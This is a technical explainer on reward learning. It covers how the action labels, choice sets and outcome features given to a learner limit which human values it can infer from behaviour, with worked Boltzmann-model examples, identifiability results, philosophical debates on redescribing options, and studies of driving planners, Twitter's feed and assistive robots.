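# How the vocabulary used to describe actions limits which values a learner can infer

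## How a learner infers values from choices

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers what people want by observing their choices, such as which routes they drive, which answers they prefer and when they reach for an off switch. The system needs a list of possible actions and a set of terms for describing their outcomes, and engineers often take one or both from records of human behavior. For instance, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected the paths and speeds of human drivers for *SparseDriveV2*, grouped similar ones and kept a representative of each group. Their self-driving planner can choose only among combinations of these representatives, and it drives the one it scores highest.

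A vocabulary of this kind may protect people, but it may also hide some of what they want. A car that can only choose from human maneuvers is unlikely to invent a bizarre one. But Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner could infer little from logs of clicks and scrolling about which physical activities people prefer, and nothing about people who can barely use a computer. Whether the vocabulary protects people or hides what they want depends on which part of the learner uses it, and seeing why requires first understanding how the learner infers values.

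### The basic terms

An action is one thing that someone does at one moment, such as a turn at a junction. Deciding what counts as an action can mean taking a position on a contentious question about the mind. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow an action will pass it on as evidence of what the pilot values, without anyone having argued that it is.

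A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions from start to finish, such as a whole drive. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A demonstration is recorded human behavior that the learner learns from. In a preference comparison, a person picks the better of two candidates, such as two trajectories or two chatbot answers.

A reward function gives each action or outcome a number that represents how much someone values it. The number usually depends on features, which are measurable aspects of what happens. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned a reward for every road segment from users' recorded trips. The situations are road segments, the actions are turns, and the features include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type. The system's suggestions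 matched the routes people took more often than the older method's did, by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers, but the global model matched a driver's whole route exactly on only about half of trips.

The support of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives more than zero probability. If no driver ever turns left at some junction, the left turn lies outside the support of the drivers' policy there. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, write the matching restriction on a learner as follows, with $\pi_H$ for the policy behind the data and $\pi$ for the learner's:

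$$\pi_H(a \mid s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

The learner may not take action $a$ in situation $s$ if the people never took it there. Any action they did take is allowed, however rarely they took it. Some methods set a minimum frequency. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts an action as supported only if its probability exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. With a threshold of 1%, a turn that one driver in two hundred makes is excluded, whatever that driver's reasons were.

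### From reward to choice and back

Rudolf Kálmán posed the problem of inferring motives from behavior in 1964, in control engineering. Economists developed their own version, with McFadden modeling single choices in 1973 and Rust extending the model to sequences of choices in 1987. Ng and Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function to learn behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions and finds that they converged on much the same mathematics.

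At its center is the Boltzmann model. People choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $C$ is the choice set (the options the person could have chosen), $c$ is the option the person picked, and $r$ is the reward function. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person picks the best option almost every time.

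Suppose a driver has two routes to work, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The exponential of 1 is about 2.72 and that of 0 is 1, so the driver takes A with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%, and B the other 27% of the time. Rewards of 101 and 100 would give the same split, since the probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards.

Now run it backward. The learner does not know the rewards, but it entertains two hypotheses: either A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, or the reverse. It starts with even odds and sees the driver take A once. Bayes' rule tells it to weight each hypothesis by how probable that hypothesis made the observation:

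$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\,P(r)$$

A driver who prefers A takes it 73% of the time, and a driver who prefers B takes A 27% of the time. After one trip along A, the learner's belief that the driver prefers A rises from 50% to 73%. A second trip along A raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. A trip along B cancels one along A. However many trips it sees, the learner cannot infer a preference that was not among its initial hypotheses, such as a preference for whichever route the driver did not take yesterday.

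Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. The maximum-entropy distribution, which adds no further assumptions, is then the Boltzmann distribution, and the size of the shortfall determines $\beta$. The driver above earns 0.73 on average where 1 was possible, a shortfall of 0.27. If the shortfall had been 0.05, $\beta$ would have been about 2.9.

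Economists derive the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In Rawat and Rust's account, the person always takes the best option but knows things the observer does not. If those hidden considerations follow a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look exactly like Boltzmann choices to the observer. The driver's trips along B, which the first derivation treats as lapses, would then have a reason behind them, such as a bakery on the way, that the learner's vocabulary leaves out. A learner that works only from the formula cannot distinguish a lapse from a reason it has no terms to describe.

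Researchers who use the Boltzmann model know that it is a convenient simplification. Skalse and Abate argue in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the real relation between preference and behavior is much more complex than any model in current use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a person who fit the Boltzmann model exactly would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly before choosing noisily among them, which is an odd picture of limited rationality.

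With two options, the Boltzmann model is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard tool for training language models on human preference comparisons. The usual practice is to hold $\beta$ fixed across all comparisons, but Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that people attend to some differences far more than to others. A near 50–50 split may then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that few people noticed. The predicted choice probability depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in reward, so a difference of 1 with full attention ($\beta = 1$) and a difference of 10 with a tenth of the attention ($\beta = 0.1$) both give a 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward answer.

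Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. The votes contained more cycles, roughly of the form A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, than sampling noise explains, and no single reward function can represent such cycles. Uneven attention would produce them, but so would disagreement among the voters, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The cause therefore cannot be determined from the votes alone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to vary $\beta$ from one comparison to the next so that judgments likely to reflect a bias count for less.

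### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues showed that one scheme can describe nearly all human feedback to a robot as a choice, whether a person picks between two routes, shouts at the robot, or pulls its plug. The scheme consists of a choice set and a grounding function, $\psi$, which turns each option into robot behavior that a reward function can score.

The off switch shows why the second ingredient, the grounding function, is necessary. Suppose a person switches off a robot partway through a trajectory. The person could have pressed the button or done nothing, but neither option has a reward by itself, because the reward function scores only trajectories. The grounding function $\psi$ therefore maps "do nothing" to the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and "off" to the same trajectory up to the moment of the press, followed by standing still. The learner can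 then compare the two trajectories using the Boltzmann formula, with $r(\psi(c))$ in place of $r(c)$. When an option corresponds to many possible trajectories, the learner uses their average reward.

| What the person does | Choice set | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | Those two | The trajectory itself |
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
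| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or do nothing | Halting on the spot, or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction in the domain | All trajectories consistent with the words |
| Writes a proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behavior it produces in the training environment |
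| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past human behavior that leads to that state |

A pristine carpet next to a worn path is an example of the last row. People must have been walking around the carpet, so the robot can infer that it should too, even though nobody gave it an instruction.

The values a learner can infer from a choice depend on which options the person passed over. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. If a person is shown a path over the rug and a path around it and picks the second, that is evidence that they want the robot to avoid rugs, but not that they want it to reach the far side, because both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates a path around the rug, that is evidence that they want the robot to reach the far side, because they could have demonstrated a path that stopped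 halfway.

Demonstrations therefore provide more information than comparisons, but the learner has to assume what the options were. In a comparison, it knows the two options because it displayed them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can spoil the inference from a demonstration.

In simulations of this trade-off, the learner had to infer how much a simulated person liked each color in grid worlds of 25 by 25 colored cells. Demonstrations helped the learner most at the start, but their benefit then leveled off. Learning from comparisons was slower but eventually gave more precise estimates, and a learner that could ask for either did best. But the simulated person chose without error and the learner worked from a suitable list of trajectories, so these experiments show the value of a large choice set when the learner's model of that set is correct.

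The scheme is still used. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to express demonstrations and off-switch presses in a common form, and defines the reward function as a weighted sum of features.

### Three places where a vocabulary enters

A learner that infers values from choices can use a vocabulary in three separate places. The first is the set of actions the learner itself may take. The second is the choice set, the options the learner assumes the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) explicitly distinguishes this set from the robot's action space. The third is the outcome vocabulary, the features or concepts the learner uses to score what happens.

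These are easy to confuse because a single word, such as "route", can appear in all of them. Suppose a driver takes a paved road to work although an unpaved track is just as quick, and an engineer deletes the track from the system.

If the engineer deletes driving down the track from the learner's own actions, the car never goes that way, which is safer if the track floods. The learner can still observe that the driver avoids the track and correctly infer her tastes.

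If the engineer deletes it from the choice set, only the paved road remains. The Boltzmann formula then gives the driver's choice a probability of 1 under every reward function, and the learner's beliefs after watching her are exactly what they were before. Her dislike of the track has left no trace. (Adding an option the person never had, or never noticed, does damage in the other direction. Freedman and colleagues give the case of a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts because she overlooked the cheap ones.)

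Suppose the engineer keeps both routes everywhere but deletes road surface from the outcome vocabulary, and the routes match on every remaining feature. Every reward function over those features then gives the two routes the same score. The learner predicts that the driver will choose each route half the time, attributes her consistent preference to chance, and is as likely to send her down the track as along the road.

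Deleting an action from the list of what the car can do can make the car safer, but deleting it from the list of what the person can do can prevent the learner from inferring the values behind that action. Restricting the learner's own actions also has a drawback. *What is narrow value learning?* notes that a system which only imitates its supervisor can do no better than the supervisor, while people can often judge behavior they could not perform, and may want a machine to do things they would not do themselves, such as handling hot objects. In those cases, the learner's options should include actions the person could not have demonstrated.

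A richer outcome vocabulary is not always an improvement. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers to a prompt, in which two-thirds of judgments favor the first answer over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first. A reward model whose features do not distinguish the first answer from the third must give both the same reward, so it predicts an even split between them, although people prefer the third two to one. Adding the missing feature allows the model to give all three answers different rewards, but no set of rewards can fit the cycle of preferences. In experiments on three sets of real preference data, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The coarser model omits the disagreement among people rather than resolving it.

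In deployed designs, the same list of actions may both limit what the machine can do and describe what the human did. *CoSel* (2026) builds a driving planner on the same kind of trajectory vocabulary as Sun and colleagues, and sensibly always keeps a stopping maneuver among the candidates. Designers commonly train such planners by treating the vocabulary entry closest to what the expert driver did as the right answer, though *CoSel* departs from this method. This rounds off the record of the human's behavior, so a driver's small habitual swerve around a pothole may be recorded as driving straight on.

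## What a set of action labels can express

When a designer files a swerve around a pothole under "straight on", two different acts end up with one label. Every action vocabulary does this somewhere, because people can move in more ways than any list can hold. A vocabulary is therefore a map from detailed acts to labels. Write $\phi(a)$ for the label of act $a$, and suppose that the learner's reward function $R$ gives each label a number. Then

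$$\phi(a) = \phi(b) \;\Rightarrow\; R(\phi(a)) = R(\phi(b))$$

A preference is expressible in a vocabulary if some reward function over that vocabulary can represent it. Two acts with the same label get the same reward, so no preference between them is expressible. For example, if swerving around the pothole and driving through it share a label, the reward function can't give swerving a higher reward, however much the driver cares about the car's suspension.

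A label that covers different acts can also distort how they compare with acts under other labels. Suppose someone prefers driving slowly to cycling, and cycling to driving fast. If the label "drive" covers both kinds of driving, a reward function has to rank both above cycling, both below it, or both equal to it, and none of these rankings matches the person's preferences.

### Four ways to get to work

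Suppose a person chooses among four ways to get to work according to the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, and the log records only "drive" or "not drive".

| Act | Reward | How often the person does it | Label in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving slowly | 3 | 78.3% | Drive |
| Driving fast | −2 | 0.5% | Drive |
| Cycling | 1 | 10.6% | Not drive |
| Walking | 1 | 10.6% | Not drive |

The log shows "drive" on 78.8% of days and "not drive" on the other 21.2%. A learner that applies the Boltzmann model to the two labels needs two rewards whose exponentials stand in that ratio. It can always find them, because the exponentials of the acts under a label simply add up:

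$$R(\ell) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a:\, \phi(a) = \ell} e^{\beta r(a)}$$

For "drive" this gives $\log(e^3 + e^{-2})$, or about 3.0, and for "not drive" it gives $\log(e + e)$, or about 1.7. The recorded actions determine only the gap of 1.3 between them. Using 3.0 and 1.7 as the levels puts the labels on the same scale as the original rewards.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves two identities that explain what such a number measures. It equals the average reward of the acts under the label, weighted by how often the person does each, plus the entropy of the person's choice among them, which is a measure of how evenly the choices are spread. "Drive" is worth 2.97 on average and gets 0.04 for entropy, since the person nearly always drives slowly. "Not drive" is worth 1 on average and gets 0.69. On the economists' reading of the Boltzmann model, that 0.69 is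 a real benefit: a person who can look at the sky and then decide whether to cycle or walk does better than one who has to cycle. (It also grows with the number of similar acts under the label, which makes the learned reward sensitive to how finely the vocabulary divides them.)

The learner now recommends "drive", but that label does not specify how fast the car goes. If the car drives as people do, slowly on 99.3% of trips, the person gets about 2.97, and the recommendation is good. If it chooses between slow and fast driving at random, the person gets 0.5, which is worse than cycling. If an engineer has tuned the car to arrive as early as possible, it always drives fast and the person gets −2. The recommendation is better than cycling only if the car drives fast on less than 40% of trips.

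This is a fairly strong argument for taking both the action vocabulary and the way each action is carried out from human behavior. The value the learner assigned to "drive" was correct for the way people drive, and it stays correct as long as the car copies them. In Sun and colleagues' planner, each action in the vocabulary is a specific path at specific speeds, so there is little left to decide about how to carry it out. The risk is greater when one component learns the value of a broad label and another uses its own criterion to decide how to carry it out. The same risk arises when a system learns its own codebook of actions and then has to turn each code back into movement.

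The engineer could not detect the problem from the log, because the two-label model predicts the frequency of "drive" perfectly and a million more entries would not change the learned rewards. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue more generally that a model of travel can match the paths people take without recovering their preferences, and that a reward that reproduces current behavior may still mispredict the response to a toll or a closed road. They hold that good predictions on held-out trips support claims about prediction, but that testing whether a model has recovered preferences requires an intervention or data for which the true values are known.

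### Preferences that behavior leaves open

Now suppose the log distinguishes all four acts. The learner can take the logarithm of each frequency, which gives −0.24 for driving slowly, −5.24 for driving fast, and −2.24 for cycling and for walking. These are the original rewards with 3.24 subtracted from each, so every difference is correct, including the 5 points between slow and fast driving. Measuring that difference well requires a long log, because the person drives fast only about once in 190 trips.

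A preference is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would single it out. An inexpressible preference can never be identified, but an expressible one may also fail to be, and in sequences of choices this is the normal case. Someone who turns left at a junction may enjoy the turn or may enjoy where it leads. For sequences, the Boltzmann model replaces the immediate reward of an action with its long-run score $Q$:

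$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s')]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $P$ gives the probabilities of the possible next situations, $V(s')$ is the value of being in $s'$ and acting from there on, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The formula sets $\beta$ to 1. A learner who observes the choices can infer how the scores of different actions compare, but not how much of each score is immediate reward and how much is the value of what follows.

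How much this leaves open is known exactly. Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same policy if and only if there is some function $\Phi$, giving one number to each situation, such that for every $s$ and $a$

$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[\Phi(s')]$$

The right-hand side is called a shaping term. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for economists' models in 2002. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the corresponding result for machine learning. One direction of the result is easy to show. Adding a shaping term to the reward raises the long-run score of every action in situation $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between scores stay the same, and so does the policy.

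For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $\Phi$ be 10 in a seaside town and 0 everywhere else. The shaping term subtracts 9 from the reward of every action that leads into the town and adds 10 to the reward of every action taken there. When a driver is deciding whether to enter the town, the 10 is one step away, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the 9 that was subtracted. A driver who hates the road into town and loves being there can therefore drive identically to one who has no feelings about either.

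Cao and colleagues count how much of the reward function the policy leaves undetermined. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions in each, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must sum to 1. For a hundred junctions with three turns at each, that leaves 100 of the 300 numbers free. The free numbers are the values of the situations, because for any value function, exactly one reward function yields both that value function and the observed policy.

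These results assume that the person takes every available action at least occasionally. If the person always took the best action, a log of their behavior would show which action they preferred but not how strongly. A reward function that gives every action the same reward would then fit any behavior, because it makes every action optimal. The learner can measure the strength of a Boltzmann chooser's preferences because the chooser sometimes takes worse actions.

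The shaping ambiguity is often harmless. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that observed behavior still determines the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment works as it did when the data were collected. Along a trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for the one from the starting situation, which is the same for every policy. A learner can even use the logarithm of the observed action probabilities as its reward function and compare policies correctly. But if the learner misses the driver's unexpressed preference for going slowly, the car could do harm even on the same roads and on the same day.

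Shaping terms begin to matter when the world changes. Suppose the turn that used to lead into the seaside town now leads onto a bypass that goes past it. A learner with the altered reward function still subtracts 9 for the turn, even though the 10 that used to offset it no longer follows. Predicting the effects of such changes is the reason economists estimate preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. The rate had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the owners would behave under other rates.

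One of researchers' two main ways to remove the ambiguity is to declare the reward of a single action in every situation. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, and the cost of a new engine came from the model's specification rather than from the data. Kang shows that declaring one action's rewards identifies all the others, given the policy, the discount factor and the way actions lead to new situations. The declared rewards have to be right, however. By the theorem, wrong ones fit existing behavior just as well and lead to errors only after the environment changes.

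The alternative is to watch the same person in different circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

A second environment is less helpful to a learner whose labels are too coarse. If roadworks close every route where the commuter can drive slowly, the commuter drives on 2.4% of days. The learner still assigns "drive" a reward of 3.0, so it predicts 78.8%. Both labels remain available during the roadworks, so no single pair of rewards can fit both periods. If the roadworks are not in the log, the commuter seems to have become inconsistent.

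### Redescribing the options

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether apparent inconsistency comes from the person or from how the person's choices are described. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* gives the example of a diner who picks apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that chocolate mousse is also available. Because the mousse seems irrelevant, an observer might doubt that the diner is rational.

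*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) also recounts a reply from the economist Amartya Sen, who gives the example of a modest person unwilling to take the largest piece of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the person takes the small one. When a large slice is also on offer, the medium one becomes acceptable.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that an observer can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

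A learner that knows the slices only as "small", "medium" and "large" would miss that this person would like more cake. Given one observation of each choice, the best-fitting Boltzmann rewards make the small and medium slices equally good and the large one very bad. If the vocabulary can also mark a slice as the largest on the plate, a simple reward function fits both choices. It can value the slices at 1, 2 and 3 and subtract 5 for taking the largest. When only the small and medium slices are offered, they score 1 and −3, so the person takes the small one. When all three are offered, they score 1, 2 and −2, so the person takes the medium one.

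The philosopher John Broome asked how far such redescription may go. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs his argument about a man called Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. A learner with only these three labels could do no better than to rate the options equally.

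Maurice explains that staying home would make him look like a coward if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. He therefore has four options in mind rather than three, and his ranking of them is not circular. From best to worst, they are: staying home when he could have gone to Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying home when he could have gone mountaineering.

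Broome worried that anyone could use this defense. Suppose each option's label names the alternative that the person turns down by choosing it. Three options make three pairs, so the labels turn them into six options, each of which occurs in only one pair. Transitivity constrains a person only when the same option occurs in two comparisons, so nobody could violate it. A learner using these labels could fit any record of choices, but it could predict nothing about a pair it had not seen.

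Broome proposed two ways to stop the refinement. Under a principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under a requirement of indifference, people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between outcomes when no difference justifies a preference. If fear of looking like a coward doesn't justify a preference, Maurice's circular preferences are irrational under either proposal. His two ways of staying home are a single outcome under the principle, and two outcomes that he must value equally under the requirement.

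Both answers rely on a judgment about which preferences are reasonable. Broome used this against moderate Humeans, who follow David Hume in accepting any preferences that are consistent with one another. He argued that they cannot accept either limit on redescription, and that without one their demand for consistency would rule out no preferences.

James Dreier tried to defend the Humean view by making the answer depend on what Maurice cares about. If Maurice cares about what he is turning down, his finer description of the options stands. If he just failed to notice that his choices were circular, he is irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying home, as it is when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering. Maurice can imagine this choice, though nobody can offer it to him. Mamou objects that people with good reasons for their choices can fail the test. His Mauricette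 makes the same circular choices, but only because going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home, and nothing in her story implies that she would pass. Mamou thinks standard decision theory assumes a description that contains everything relevant to the person, and provides no way to tell whether a given description does.

The designer of an action vocabulary has to settle this question before any learning starts. Giving one label to Maurice's two ways of staying home has the same effect as ruling that his worry about cowardice cannot count, even if the designer never considered it. Applying Broome's limits at least requires an argument about what is worth caring about. A vocabulary assembled from logs contains whatever distinctions the logging software made, and there is little reason to expect those to match the ones people care about. Dreier's approach seems the better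 guide here, despite its faults as a test of rationality, because it requires the designer to ask the person which distinctions matter to them.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users of Twitter, now X, such a question. As of April 2023, the site's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement, including retweeting a post, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. These are coarse action labels because "reply" covers both a friendly answer and a furious one.

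In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The second set was a baseline that already reflected people's choices about whom to follow. Participants saw the tweets from both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

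Overall, people rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the baseline, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the ratings ordinarily vary), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its selection as a whole also contained more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. After reading these tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so an observer with only the engagement data would have concluded that users were getting what they wanted.

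The small positive overall result suggests that engagement carries some information about what people value. The failure on political tweets has at least two possible explanations, and the audit does not separate them. Milli and colleagues emphasize that people may react automatically to provocative material that they would not choose on reflection. In that case, finer labels would not be enough, because the reactions themselves are a poor guide to what people value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* offers some support for the other explanation, that the labels merge different acts.

 

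That study of X's feed found that the algorithm amplified content at odds with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats. The proposed explanation is that Democrats reply to such posts to confront them, and that the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more, counting their objections as interest. Nobody has yet tested this mechanism causally.

Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by people's answers, scoring each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly twenty. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about the same.

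The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the pool held only twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The researchers suggest that people might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but that the pool may have held few. The answers were also a coarse vocabulary, since a "no" could mean that the reader disliked either the hostility or the party. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one, people saw much less hostile content than in the algorithm's timeline, and no more from their own side.

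## The options a person is assumed to have had

The people in the Twitter study may have rejected civil posts from their opponents, or the pool may have contained none. Every record of behavior leaves the same doubt about whether people rejected the things they did not do or never had the option.

The driver who never takes the unpaved track to work may dislike it, may find it blocked by a locked gate, or may never have noticed the turning. The log is the same in all three cases, but it reveals something about her values only in the first. In the Boltzmann model, the designer decides whether to include the track in the choice set. If it is included and the driver takes the road on 20 days out of 20, the learner will conclude that she strongly prefers the road, because a driver who liked both equally would have about a one-in-a-million chance of doing that. If the track is not included, the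 20 days provide no information about whether she likes it.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that an observer can always claim a person picked something because they ignored everything else, which makes any preference consistent with any record of choices. The learner therefore has to assume something about what the person could do and what they noticed.

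People clearly don't consider every option available to them. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* cites an experiment by Gettys and colleagues in which individual undergraduates came up with only about half of the useful actions for a realistic problem. People may also overlook options because they plan with a simplified picture of their situation. On a large website, many items go unclicked because the user never saw them, so *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) proposes estimating separately whether a user saw an item and whether they chose to click it.

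Steinhardt and Evans point out that a learner that wrongly believes someone can take an action may conclude that the person places a high value on not taking it. They also describe how a learner can mistake ignorance for a lack of desire. For example, if someone goes to a cafe that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

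### Five classes of error

Freedman and colleagues call this problem choice set misspecification. In their peanut example, flashy packaging draws the shopper's eye to the expensive packet. A robot that assumes she compared it with the cheap one will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They classify such errors by how the robot's assumed options differ from the person's real ones, and by whether the person could choose the best option on either list, as judged by the person's own values. They set aside cases in which the person does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot would then know that its list was wrong and could fall back on a safe policy. Five classes remain:

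| Class | The robot's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a list containing only options the person had can't include a better one that they lacked.

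The regret figures come from simulations in four 20-by-20 grid worlds where lava covers some of the squares. The robot starts in one corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal worth 2 points in the opposite corner. It has to infer how the person values touching lava and taking each extra step. For each class, Freedman and colleagues generated 24 pairs of lists at random. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list, and the robot learned from that path twice, once using the person's list and once using the wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list, so a negative figure means the wrong list helped.

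The median regret was zero in every class, which suggests that the wrong list often did not change the robot's beliefs enough to change its path. But in class B3, a few very large regrets raised the average, and the largest was 24.7 points.

The disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the path the person had rejected and added shorter paths with less lava. The person's path was therefore the longest on the list and touched the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys, when they disliked both. With a class B2 list, which also included the rejected path, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava but still inferred that they liked long journeys.

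Swapping the person's list with the robot's turns class A1 into class A2, and vice versa, and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if any two lists are as likely to occur one way around as the other and the person would give the same demonstration from either. Each loss from using the first list in place of the second then matches an equal gain from the reverse mistake. A wrong list can produce a gain because it can happen to push the robot toward the person's true values more strongly than the evidence warrants. In practice, the losses and gains need not cancel, because a designer who always assumes that people could have done anything makes the same mistake every time.

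A final experiment tested a more realistic error. People tend to hear "goal" as "end", so the simulated person considered only paths that finished at the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. When the person demonstrated a long path through some lava, the robot inferred that they had rejected the lava-free path. The regret was 0.666. The robot was less confident than it would have been with the right list of options, but it still acted badly.

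### A cup of coffee

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider people who teach an assistive robot arm by steering it with a joystick. A user wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but can't coordinate its joints well, and even their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the user could have shown any movement the arm can make, so a robot that uses them learns to spill the coffee.

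Suppose the user can spill either 75% or 100%. The robot considers two hypotheses, that the user wants the cup upright or that they want to spill the coffee, and gives them even odds. The reward is minus the fraction spilled under the first hypothesis and plus the fraction spilled under the second, and $\beta$ is 5. If the robot knows the user's true options, then

$$P(75\% \mid \text{upright}) = \frac{e^{-3.75}}{e^{-3.75} + e^{-5}} \approx 0.78, \qquad P(75\% \mid \text{spill}) = \frac{e^{3.75}}{e^{3.75} + e^{5}} \approx 0.22$$

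By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief that the user wants the cup upright rises from 50% to 78%. The same calculation with other lists gives very different answers:

| Spills the robot thinks possible | Chance of a 75% spill if the user wants the cup upright | Chance if the user wants to spill | Belief in "upright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 1.7% | 20.5% | 8% |
| 75 or 100% (the truth) | 78% | 22% | 78% |
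| 75% only | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A second identical demonstration makes the first robot's inference less accurate. The probability it assigns to "upright" falls to 0.7%, while the probability assigned by the robot with the true list rises to 92%.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove four propositions about such errors. For the first three, they assume that the user is perfectly rational and always gives the best demonstration they can, that the robot's list includes this demonstration, and that no two demonstrations earn the same reward. The robot then keeps the reward functions that make the demonstration the best option on its list and assigns zero probability to the rest.

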